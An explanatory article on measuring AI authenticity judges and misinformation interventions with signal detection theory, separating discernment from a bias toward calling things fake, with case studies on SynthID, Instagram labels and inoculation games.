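# Measuring AI authenticity judges by discernment rather than rejection rate

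## Two ways an authenticity judge can be wrong

An authenticity judge is an AI system that judges whether content is genuine. The content may be a photograph, video, voice recording, essay or factual claim. The judge may be a specialised detector or a general chatbot that someone has asked, "Is this real?"

An authenticity judge can wrongly accept a fake or wrongly reject something genuine. The obvious thing to test is whether it accepts fakes, by showing it some and counting how many it catches. But this test includes nothing genuine, so a judge can get a perfect score by answering "fake" every time.

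### What the judges take as evidence

Forensic detectors search the content itself for traces of how it was made. In images, most of these traces are too fine for the eye to see. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) lists several that existing detectors use, including odd patterns in an image's spatial frequencies (roughly, its mix of coarse and fine detail), pixel relations and texture. Other detectors have a generative model rebuild the image and measure how closely the copy matches the original, on the theory that a generator copies its own kind of output better than photographs. A 2024 survey by the US standards agency NIST lists another trace, the faint noise that a camera's sensor leaves in its pictures.

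Video detectors can look for flaws within each frame and compare frames to find objects that may move inconsistently from one moment to the next. *MTOR* (2026), which proposes a video detector, also treats the opposite fault, footage that changes too little and too evenly over time, as a cue.

Text gives detectors less evidence. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is given the words before it, since language models tend to pick likely words. Others, like the commercial detector Pangram, are classifiers that identify AI writing from patterns such as word choice.

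Watermark readers instead look for a mark that the generator added on purpose. The best known is Google DeepMind's SynthID, an imperceptible signal in images, video or audio. In October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a standalone public tool for reading it. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page, the tool covers content from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow. OpenAI's own checking tool reads both SynthID marks and Content Credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that state which tool made it and when. For text, OpenAI uses a watermark named textGrain, which nudges the model's random choices between words according to a secret key. A detector with the same key checks whether a passage follows the pattern more often than chance would explain.

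A watermark reader cannot establish that an image is genuine. Cropping or compression may have destroyed the mark, or the image may come from a generator that never added one. OpenAI's developer guide *Content provenance* therefore tells users to treat "not detected" as an absence of evidence, and warns that it does not prove human origin. Anyone who takes "no watermark found" to mean "genuine" is drawing their own conclusion, and will mistake every unmarked fake for a genuine image. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes retrieval-based detectors, which don't use watermarks and instead look an item up in a database of stored AI output.

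When a user uploads an image to Google's Gemini app and asks whether AI made it, the app checks for a SynthID watermark and also applies the model's own reasoning (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). That reasoning relies on knowledge of the world and the overall sense of a scene. *Generalizable Detection of AI Generated Images with Large Models* (2026) argues that this makes such models less sensitive to the low-level traces that small specialised detectors use. For example, a chatbot may notice a hand with six fingers but miss a strange frequency pattern.

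Automated fact-checkers judge whether the claims in a piece of content are true, not whether a machine made it. They compare claims with databases of earlier fact-checks or structured facts, and look for statements that contradict each other.

### Four outcomes

These systems have little in common technically, but once each has to answer "fake" or "genuine", its verdicts fall into the same four boxes.

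| | Judge answers "fake" | Judge answers "genuine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is fake** | Fake caught (a hit) | Fake missed (a miss) |
| **Item is genuine** | Genuine rejected (a false alarm) | Genuine accepted (a correct rejection) |

The names in brackets are the traditional ones. "Correct rejection" can be confusing here because it means the judge correctly rejected the idea that the item was fake, and so accepted the item as authentic. The labels also depend on which answer counts as the signal. Here the signal is fakery, but some misinformation research uses truth as the signal, so a "hit" is a true story that someone believed.

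Each row of the table adds up to all the items of its kind, so one number from each row is enough to describe the whole table. For example, a judge that catches 85 of 100 fakes has missed the other 15. The usual pair is the detection rate, which is the share of fakes that the judge calls fake, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of genuine items that it calls fake. A test made only of fakes fills in only the top row, so it can't measure the false alarm rate.

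### Three judges on the same items

Suppose a tester shows three judges the same 100 fakes and 100 genuine items. Judge A flags everything as fake. Judge B flags 95 of the fakes and 60 of the genuine items. Judge C flags 85 of the fakes and 5 of the genuine items.

| | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Genuine accepted | Genuine rejected | Correct verdicts out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
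| Judge B | 95 | 5 | 40 | 60 | 135 |
| Judge C | 85 | 15 | 95 | 5 | 180 |

A test using only the fakes would have given judges A, B and C scores of 100, 95 and 85, ranking them in that order. Including the genuine items reverses the ranking. Judge A could have scored 100 on the fakes without looking at them, by calling every item fake.

Judge A answers "fake" for every item, so its verdicts give users no information. Judge B's flaw is harder to spot, because it sometimes answers "genuine" and it flags fakes more often than genuine items. But 60 of its 155 "fake" verdicts were wrong, compared with 5 of Judge C's 90.

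Judge B's score of 95 on the fakes is also weak evidence that it can tell fake from real. A program that answered "fake" at random 95% of the time would, on average, get the same score. The two differ only on the genuine items, where the random program would reject about 95 and Judge B rejects 60. *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News* (Batailler, Brannon and colleagues) makes the same point about people who sort news stories. A reader may label a fake story correctly because they can tell fake from real or because they call every story fake, and counting the fakes they catch doesn't show which.

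Reversing the test to use only genuine items does not help. Judge C happens to come first, accepting 95, but a fourth judge that called everything genuine would accept all 100 and miss every fake.

Even when a test includes genuine items, the overall share of correct verdicts depends on their proportion, so the two rates need reporting separately. *Beyond Generation* (2026), which tested six chatbot models as judges of face images, used 50 authentic photographs and 350 generated ones. A judge that answered "fake" to all 400 would be right 350 times, or 87.5 per cent. On the evenly split set above, Judge A, which does the same, scores 50 per cent.

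### Evidence and threshold

The counts show that Judge C does better than Judge B, but not why. Judge B might have poor evidence, or it might have good evidence and be too quick to call things fake. Signal detection theory is a way to distinguish these two possibilities.

The theory grew out of work on radar. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Jess Marcum, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, laid the groundwork in a 1947 memorandum on judging the accuracy of radar signals. According to Acoustics Today (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed the theory in the 1950s, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green turned it into a general account of how people detect faint sights and sounds.

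Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces the idea with an observer who looks down a foggy street at night and thinks someone may be approaching. The observer hears something like footsteps, sees a vague outline and perhaps smells a trace of perfume. Landy supposes that the brain combines these cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number is usually high when somebody is there and low when nobody is, but it varies with the fog, the passer-by and the observer's senses. The observer needs a cut-off, and answers "yes" when the evidence is above it.

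An authenticity judge is in the same position. Each item provides some amount of evidence of fakery. Many forensic detectors express this as a score for how likely the item is to be synthetic, and someone chooses the threshold above which the score counts as "fake". When a chatbot replies only "this looks AI-generated", nobody sees a score or sets a threshold by hand, but some items still give it more reason for suspicion than others, and it answers "fake" once there is enough.

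Some genuine items look more fake than some fakes do. Repeated compression can make the fine detail in a genuine photograph look unnatural. A person who writes in stock phrases produces predictable prose, which some text detectors treat as a sign of AI writing. A good fake may carry hardly any of the traces that a detector is built to find.

A detector might score items from 0 to 100, with genuine items scoring from 10 to 60 and fakes from 40 to 90. An item that scores between 40 and 60 could be either. With the threshold at 50, the detector misses the fakes that score below 50 and rejects the genuine items that score above it. Lowering the threshold to 40 catches every fake but also rejects all the genuine items between 40 and 60. Raising it to 60 accepts every genuine item but also all the fakes in that range. No threshold avoids both errors, and within this range, any change that reduces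 one increases the other.

Better evidence would reduce both kinds of error. If the developers found a new trace that lowered the scores of genuine items to between 10 and 45 and raised those of fakes to between 55 and 90, a threshold of 50 would sort them all correctly. Real detectors seldom separate the two groups so cleanly, but partial improvements also help. The further apart the groups' scores are, the fewer errors of one kind the judge makes for a given number of the other.

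Discernment is how far apart the groups lie. Response bias is a leaning toward one answer, caused by where the threshold sits. A tester can calculate the standard measures of discernment (d') and response bias (c) from the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

Judges B and C differ in both respects. We can estimate roughly how much of the gap a change of threshold could close by making the standard simplifying assumption that the evidence for each kind of item follows a bell curve and that the two curves are equally wide. If Judge B had a threshold high enough that it rejected only 5 genuine items, as Judge C does, it would catch about 40 fakes, compared with Judge C's 85. If Judge C had a threshold low enough that it caught 95 fakes, as Judge B does, it would reject about 15 genuine items, compared with Judge B's 60. So Judge B is too suspicious and also works from weaker evidence, and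 no threshold would make it as good as Judge C.

The same exercise shows a weakness in Judge C, which misses 15 fakes at its current threshold while Judge B misses 5. A user for whom a missed fake would be a disaster might want a lower threshold. The right setting depends on how common fakes are and how much harm each kind of error does. Judge C is still the better choice for that user, because it can catch as many fakes as Judge B with far fewer false alarms.

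Judge A's threshold for answering "fake" is so low that all 200 items exceeded it. Any judge, however good, would give the same verdicts with a low enough threshold, so a tester can't tell from them whether Judge A can distinguish real items from fake ones. If Judge A also gives scores, the tester can find out by applying a new threshold to them. If it gives only the word "fake", the tester has to get it to answer "fake" less readily, perhaps by changing its instructions, and run the 200 items again.

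## What studies of people found once true items were scored

Psychologists encountered the problem with all-fakes tests years before people began asking chatbots about photographs. To find out whether a short lesson could make people harder to fool, many of them checked whether people trusted fake news less afterwards. When other researchers also scored the true news, several of the apparent successes looked more like suspicion of news in general. The researchers who developed the lessons have since replied with a much larger analysis, and the dispute is still open.

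Most of the lessons draw on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. By analogy with vaccination, the theory holds that someone who meets a weakened dose of manipulation, along with an explanation of the trick, should be better at resisting the full-strength version later. The best-known is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility, using six techniques that include impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. People have played it more than a million times. A shorter game, Go Viral!, covers COVID-19 misinformation and has been supported by the World Health Organization and the UK Cabinet Office. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes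 five short videos, each about common manipulation techniques.

### Tests made mostly of fakes

In a typical test of Bad News, people rated the reliability of posts, most of them fake, on a scale from 1 to 7 before and after playing the game. The first large test, which Roozenbeek and van der Linden published in 2019, used three fake items and two true ones. In 2020 Basol and colleagues used 18 fake items and three true ones, and left the true ones out of their published results. Another 2020 test, by Roozenbeek and colleagues, used sets of six fake items and two true ones. The imbalance was partly due to the design, since the researchers in both 2020 tests wrote fakes to match each of the game's six techniques.

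After playing, people rated the fakes as less reliable, and the researchers took this as evidence that the game worked. But a player who had only learned to rate every item one point lower would produce the same result.

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 42 inoculation studies, found that 31 reported how much people believed misinformation and 26 reported how much they believed real information, but only 12 reported how well people told the two apart.

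### The 2023 reanalysis

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed the raw ratings from five published papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. They included the three true items that Basol and colleagues had collected but not reported.

They treated each point on the rating scale as a possible threshold for calling an item true, and calculated the share of true items and the share of fake items that passed it. From these shares they calculated each person's AUC and response bias. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Response bias runs from −1 to 1, and a higher number means a stronger leaning toward "false".

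| Test | What people did between ratings | AUC, before and after | Leaning toward "false", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019 | Bad News | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | Bad News | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues, 2020 | Tetris | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020, item set A | Bad News | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.21, 0.36 |
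| Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2020, item set B | Bad News | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.14, 0.17 |
| Maertens and colleagues, 2021, first experiment | Bad News | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |

In the 2020 test by Basol and colleagues, players became clearly more inclined to call items false. Their AUC rose by 0.02, which was not statistically significant, and people who played Tetris showed almost the same rise. The first experiment by Maertens and colleagues found a large shift toward "false" and no change in AUC. Across the five papers, the bias shift was significant in seven of the eight comparisons where people played one of the games.

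The 2019 test is an exception, because discernment improved slightly. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the two true items, which were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union in 2019. Players rated these 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, and becoming more suspicious in general was unlikely to make them doubt Brexit. The fakes were obscure inventions, such as a pay dispute delaying a season of *Game of Thrones*, and players' trust in them could more easily fall. So players who only became more suspicious in general could seem to have become more discerning.

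Basol and colleagues used true items that were about as obscure as the fakes, such as a ten-year low in the Super Bowl's overnight television ratings. Players' trust in those true items fell too.

The Go Viral! paper had a similar complication in its second study. The AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but also from 0.84 to 0.86 in the control group, so some of the players' improvement may have come from seeing the items twice.

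### Tests with more true items

A reanalysis can only use the items that the original researchers chose. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology undergraduates at the University of Victoria instead each repeated the Basol experiment with their own selection of 24 false and eight true tweets. In total, 353 people took part, about half playing Bad News and half Tetris.

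All four teams found that Bad News lowered belief in the false tweets, as the original study had. Pooled across the teams, belief ratings fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and by nearly as much, 0.51, for true ones. The AUC did not improve, and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about eight to one. One team found a somewhat larger drop for false tweets than for true ones, but the other three found no reliable difference.

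Some suspicion was reasonable, though, because three-quarters of the tweets were still false. People also leaned toward "false" even before they had played. Graham and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether players believed the tweets less or started using the rating scale more harshly.

The most impressive result in favour of the game Bad News came from India, where Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 people in 2023. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied their method to those data and found that discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations, far more than in the earlier tests. The true headlines were also not obviously true. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. If the second set was easier, scores would have risen without any learning.

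In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the experiment with 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the order of the two sets for half of them. Discernment did not improve significantly, and people did not become more suspicious overall. A sample of this size would probably reveal an effect of 0.45 but could easily miss a much smaller one. The participants also came from an online recruitment site rather than Indian universities, so this is not quite the same test.

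### The reply

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence on the other side. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* used signal detection theory, as the critics had, to reanalyse 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall.

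This analysis is a serious answer to the objection because it scored true items and separated discernment from bias. It also had far more participants than the critics' new experiments. It used a hierarchical model, which estimates each experiment's effect and the average effect together. Such a model can reveal a small gain that no single experiment could establish, if many experiments show effects in the same direction.

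The psychologist Tom Stafford reviewed the exchange in his newsletter piece *Helping people spot misinformation*. He praised the analysis for its open data and preregistration and said it had moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works. He still had doubts because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically clear signs of being fake, more experiments with the same flaw would not correct it.

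Some of the same researchers have also tried to fix the suspicion problem. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, added a short exercise at the end of the games. In the first experiment, players rated real and false headlines, guessed which manipulation technique each one used, and then learned whether they had been right. In two randomised experiments, people who got feedback were better a week later at recognising both misinformation and real news than people who had only played the game. In four further surveys inside the games, feedback helped mainly with recognising real news. Those surveys compared players from different periods, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

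The game teaches people what manipulation looks like, and the feedback exercise also tells them when they have wrongly doubted something real, so it makes sense that the exercise would help. But the gain may be small. In the largest of the surveys, with 2,558 players, discernment improved by only 0.06 standard deviations with feedback, according to Seabrooke and colleagues' table. The clearer benefit was that feedback limited how much more suspicious players became, with a shift toward "false" of 0.16 with feedback and 0.35 without it.

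Newer experiments suggest that lessons about manipulation don't have to make people cynical. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, taught US adults the persuasion strategies that recur in false claims. One version added a reminder that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. The 749 participants, across five conditions, each rated seven true claims and 13 false ones. Average belief in the true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7 in every condition, even when the lesson came without the reminder.

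The benefit was less certain. Compared with no briefing, the full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. On claims that people said were unfamiliar, it widened the gap by a statistically significant 0.42 points. Guo and colleagues planned the familiarity test in advance, so this is better evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it still needs repeating.

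*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also found that one inoculation helped people judge false statements that argued for delaying climate action, though only by about 0.11 standard deviations. It had no meaningful effect on how they judged true statements on either side of the issue, or false statements in favour of climate action.

### Why the analyses disagree

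*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, another pooled analysis, supports the critics. It combined data from 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older people all made participants more inclined to call items false, but no better at telling true from false. Financial incentives improved discernment without adding suspicion, which suggests that people can sometimes do better when they try harder.

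*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions* has less data on inoculation than Simchon and colleagues' 33 experiments, though the totals look similar. According to its supplement, the main analysis included only 729 people who had received inoculation, compared with 5,015 who had received media literacy training. An extended analysis raised the number to 2,711, plus 1,466 who had received inoculation with feedback. The finding that feedback alone had no significant effect is based on 57 people, so it provides very little evidence about the exercises Leder and colleagues tested.

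The researchers also treated ratings differently, turning rating scales into categories to calculate discernment and bias. Where a scale had a midpoint, they treated midpoint ratings as missing and then dropped people with missing values, which removed 27.68 per cent of participants. This rule probably removed many people from inoculation studies, because the Bad News tests used seven-point scales. It also excluded people who were willing to say they weren't sure.

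The choice of studies also matters because the five papers that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed covered two games, whereas Simchon and colleagues also included videos. A video that explains a false dilemma might well have different side effects from a game that rewards spreading lies. Which laboratory produced the data doesn't explain the whole disagreement, though, because the five papers also came from proponents of inoculation.

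The choice of test items can also skew the results. In many Bad News tests, the fakes illustrated the techniques players had just learned. Players might score higher by spotting those techniques without getting better at judging the news they actually see. True items can skew the results in either direction. Very famous ones hide any growth in suspicion, while true stories with emotional language could make a useful lesson look harmful.

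Discernment is also hard to measure with few true items. With two true items and six fakes, a person's AUC depends on only 12 comparisons. The resulting scores are noisy, so failing to find a significant gain is weak evidence that there was none. For the 96 people who played Bad News in the 2020 Basol experiment, the confidence interval for the change in discernment ran from −0.11 to 0.29 standard deviations, which is consistent with a modest improvement.

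In the 2023 reanalysis, the AUC rose by between 0.01 and 0.03 in seven of the eight game comparisons and did not change in the other. It did not rise consistently in the control groups. A small real gain would fit both these results and the larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues. The two sides may therefore be closer on discernment than their papers' titles suggest.

The studies disagree more about suspicion. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that it nearly always rose, and Graham and colleagues found the same in new data, but the 33-experiment analysis found no overall increase. The mix of games and videos or the items themselves might explain the difference, but nobody has yet shown which. The most useful next experiment would be a large randomised one from an independent laboratory, with equal numbers of true and false items and with fakes that were not written to fit the lesson.

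### Doubting true news

Whether extra suspicion is a problem depends partly on how suspicious people already are. If most people believed nearly everything, making them warier might do some good even if their discernment didn't improve.

Pfänder and Altay, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference, and 298 of the 303 effects were in that direction.

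Pfänder and Altay then compared the two kinds of error. On a scale from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 1 (completely accurate), the average rating was about 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news. Ideal ratings would be 0 and 1, so people were off by 0.36 on false news and by 0.40 on true news. In the full meta-analysis, this skepticism bias, the larger error on true news, was 0.32 standard deviations and appeared in 203 of the 303 cases. Differences between mean ratings can mix up discernment and bias, but the main findings held when they calculated d' and c for the studies with raw data.

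The skepticism bias is less solid than the discernment result because it depends on how researchers ask the question. It was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale, about 0.22 where people answered yes or no, and close to zero on seven-point scales. It was also larger when headlines came with pictures. The false items were stories that fact-checkers had already debunked, so people might do worse on false stories that no fact-checker has noticed.

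People showed a skepticism bias of 0.58 toward news that favoured the other political side, and no significant bias either way toward news that favoured their own. They told true from false about equally well in both cases.

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that people are quite good at telling true from false, and that rejecting true information that conflicts with their existing views is a bigger source of wrong beliefs than accepting false information that fits them. If they are right, a campaign that only teaches people to doubt addresses the smaller problem and could make the larger one worse. A later review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), separates three influences on these judgments: how well someone discerns truth, how readily they call things true in general,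 and how much they favour their own side.

The last of these is easy to miss in an overall score. Someone who believes every story that flatters their party and rejects every story that flatters the other could appear to have no leaning, because the two tendencies cancel out.

These findings do not show which lessons work. Pfänder and Altay have also been pooling experiments on warning labels, media literacy and other interventions. In June 2025 slides, *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, they said it was not yet clear whether such interventions help people tell true items from false ones or just make them more skeptical.

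### From readers to machines

We can't predict which way an AI judge will lean from the biases found in people, but testers can make the same mistakes with both. A tester who includes genuine items but leaves them out of the score, as Basol and colleagues did, can mistake added suspicion for better judgment. The same confusion can arise when researchers try to improve a model. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gave language models inoculation messages and other warnings, and found that most of these warnings shifted bias more than discernment.

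The genuine items also have to be ones the judge could plausibly get wrong. A world-famous photograph that a chatbot recognises at once is like the Brexit headline. The chatbot may accept it and still reject ordinary photographs from people's phones.

People who test machines also need more genuine items than the early psychologists used. Having 13,564 people rate two true headlines at least shows how readers vary, even if it reveals little about other headlines. But a single detector that gives one verdict on each of two genuine photographs can only have a measured false alarm rate of 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

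## Deciding what counts as genuine, synthetic and false

To count false alarms, we must first decide which items are genuine. An untouched photograph is clearly genuine, but many people now use AI-based editing software to brighten a face or remove graininess. Whether a judge is wrong to call one of those pictures "AI" depends on the definition of "genuine".

### Four questions behind one verdict

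A "fake" verdict could be an answer to any of these questions:

- Did AI play any part in making or editing the item?
- Does the item show something materially different from what a camera or microphone recorded?
- Is the caption or claim that comes with it true?
- Does the file carry a particular company's watermark?

The right answers can differ for a single item, as these invented examples show.

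| Item | AI involved? | Meaning changed? | Caption or claim true? | Google watermark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flood photo, brightened with a Google AI tool | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| True report of a flood, illustrated with an image from an AI generator that adds no watermark | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Untouched flood footage, captioned with the wrong year | No | No | No | No |
| Flood photo with a rescue boat cut out by hand, captioned "No help came" | No | Yes | No | No |

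Content is synthetic if AI made or materially altered it, so only the illustration is synthetic. False content conveys something untrue, however it was made, so the misdated footage and the photo with the missing boat are both false. The brightened photo is neither, even though AI helped produce it.

Fact-checkers meet these combinations in practice. In a trial of AI chatbots, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked about an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight. A passenger really had nearly gone out of the window, but most of the chatbots wrongly said that the picture was real too. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* describes the opposite combination, in which Google's AI summaries repeated false captions on real footage. A forensic detector would correctly find nothing wrong with that footage.

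Even labelling an item true or false requires an exact claim. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes an AI-generated picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, which spread after he went into hospital in June. It was true that McConnell had been in hospital, but false that the picture was a photo of him there.

The choice of question can change a judge's score a great deal, even when its verdicts stay the same. Suppose a tester collects 100 real photographs, 20 of which have AI-enhanced lighting. The judge flags all 20, plus 4 of the other 80. If the question is whether AI played any part, the 20 are correct detections and the false alarm rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent. If the question is whether the meaning changed, all 100 photographs are genuine and the false alarm rate is 24 per cent.

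### Five photographs and Google's detector

On 21 October 2026, shortly after Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public, Full Fact (2026) published an investigation into five images that politicians had shared. The detector had labelled all five as "made or edited" with AI, but the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

These five cases may not all be false alarms, because the investigation's headline describes the images only as "apparently real". The tool may have reported watermarks that weren't there, or it may have correctly detected watermarks left by an AI editing feature. The posters' statements are useful evidence but not conclusive, since a politician may not know what an aide did to a picture before it was posted, and someone accused of sharing an AI image has a reason to deny it.

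Google's update suggests the company accepted that something needed fixing, but it does not establish how the five pictures were made. To find out, an investigator would want the original camera files, a record of the edits and confirmation of whether each posted file contained a watermark.

If someone had brightened one of the photos with AI, the verdict "made or edited" would be literally correct, but many readers would think the scene was invented. A tester checking for any use of AI would count the verdict as a correct detection. One checking whether the photo's meaning had changed would count it as a false alarm if they read it as "fake", though the tool's wording doesn't really address whether the meaning changed.

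Five disputed images cannot establish a false alarm rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many genuine images the tool checked, including those it did not flag.

### What a watermark result can show

The wording "made or edited" is vague because of a limit of the watermark. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, Google said a watermark can't show whether AI generated a whole image or just modified an existing one.

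Full Fact's *Story about struggling nurse posted on MP’s social media accounts is ‘fictional’* points out that the edit could be as small as brightening the picture. The story's image carried a SynthID watermark, but the fact-checkers also looked for other signs that the scene wasn't real. They found blurry text on the wheelie bins and uniform logos, and a front door with odd proportions. No watermark could show whether the nurse's story itself was true.

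A SynthID mark doesn't always mean that a Google tool made the image. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used the SynthID mark on a picture of the British home secretary to trace it to OpenAI's tools. A tester who wants to know which company's tool made an image therefore has to record more than whether the mark is present.

A missing watermark is much weaker evidence than a detected one. The generator may not add watermarks, the mark may be damaged, or the detector may not recognise that company's marks. In July 2026, eWeek's reporter tried a few images on two tools. Gemini recognised a cropped image from Google's model but not one from ChatGPT. OpenAI's tool recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it and images from Gemini. Some of those results may be out of date because Google's public detector now covers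 OpenAI's images, but the test shows how one tool could recognise an image that another misses.

A better watermark reader would only partly solve this. Suppose a tester has 100 real photographs and 100 AI images, and only 40 of the AI images come from generators that add a watermark. A reader that finds 36 of those watermarks will return "no watermark found" for the 100 photographs and 64 AI images, so about 39 per cent of the items with that result are AI-made. If the reader found all 40 watermarks, the figure would still be 37.5 per cent.

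The tester should therefore count "no watermark found" as no answer when the question is whether AI played any part, and report how often that result occurs. If the question is only whether the file has a watermark, "no" can be correct even for an AI image. Chatbots complicate this, since Lead Stories (2026) and The Intercept (2026) both got inconsistent watermark results from Gemini.

### Instagram's AI label

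Instagram's "AI Content" label is an example of a system checking for one thing while users read the result as another. In September 2026 The Verge reported that the label was appearing on the wrong images. According to gen-ai.news' summary, *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026), users had found it on photos they had edited with ordinary tools, including the background remover in the design program Canva, while some AI-generated images had no label. AInauten's summary of the same report adds that the users said they had not used generative AI to create or edit the pictures.

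These are user complaints, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how common they are. How to classify the Canva example also depends on whether the definition covers any use of AI or only generative AI, because a background remover can use AI to find a person's outline without generating anything new.

Meta, which owns Instagram, gives a partial explanation. If an editing program uses AI to change an image's size or colour, the file may contain a signal that records this, and Meta's help page says its systems read such signals when deciding whether to apply a label. Photographers complained about this in 2024, when the label read "Made with AI". According to TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, replied, "It's just the metadata on the image". Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture.

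PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) describes a test in which the writer removed a speck of dust from a photo with Photoshop's Generative Fill, and Instagram labelled the photo as AI. When he pasted the same image into a new document and uploaded that, no label appeared. The picture was the same in both files, so the label can't have depended on what it showed. The label may have been accurate about the file's metadata, but it was misleading about whether the photograph was genuine.

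On 2 December 2026, Meta announced a rule closer to what users want to know. *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that creators on Instagram and Facebook must label realistic AI-generated content but need not label images with minimal edits. Meta will limit the reach of unlabelled content that it detects, and creators can ask for a review. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) warns that wider enforcement could produce more false positives. The exemption for minimal edits helps photographers only if the detection system can distinguish minimal edits from major ones.

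### A labelling procedure

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by choosing one question and writing down the definitions before collecting verdicts. Platform rules are a reasonable place to start. YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* covers AI-made or altered content that "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". It exempts clearly unrealistic content and AI used for "production assistance". Careful people could disagree about what counts as production assistance, so the definitions also need rulings on borderline cases such as removing noise, dust spots or backgrounds.

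If the question is about truth, the definitions should also distinguish small inaccuracies from seriously misleading content. Of 112 pieces of misinformation that AI had made or altered, Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* classed 94 as creating a substantively false or misleading understanding and 18 as only narrowly inaccurate. A tester who asked only whether AI played any part would give all 112 the same label.

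Editing is a matter of degree, so it helps to grade it rather than sort everything into "edited" and "unedited". One possible scale is:

| Grade | What someone did to the recording | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changed only the file's size, compression or format | Sending a photo through a messaging app |
| 1 | Changed its general appearance | Brightening it or reducing noise |
| 2 | Changed a detail that doesn't affect its meaning | Removing a dust spot |
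| 3 | Changed something that affects its meaning | Adding or removing a person |
| 4 | Nothing, because there was no recording | Generating a whole scene |

The grade should depend on the effect of the edit rather than the tool used. Darkening a photograph is usually grade 1, but darkening it to hide an injury is grade 3. Removing the background from a product photo may change nothing important, while removing it from a news photo could hide where the event took place.

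Labellers should record separately whether AI did the editing, so that the same labels can be used for more than one question. Items at grades 3 and 4 are synthetic if AI did the work, but if the question is whether AI played any part, an AI edit at any grade counts. The tester can also report false alarm rates for each grade, which would expose a judge that rejects ordinary photographs after compression. The head of the detection company ZeroGPT acknowledged this problem to NewsGuard in May 2026.

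Each genuine item then needs evidence of its origin. The origin of AI items is easier to establish, because the tester can make them. For an audit of platform labels, a reporter at Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with AI tools and posted them on five platforms. A tester can also make genuine items by taking photographs with a known camera and keeping the original files. For other people's photographs, useful evidence includes the camera file, the photographer's account and independent pictures of the same event.

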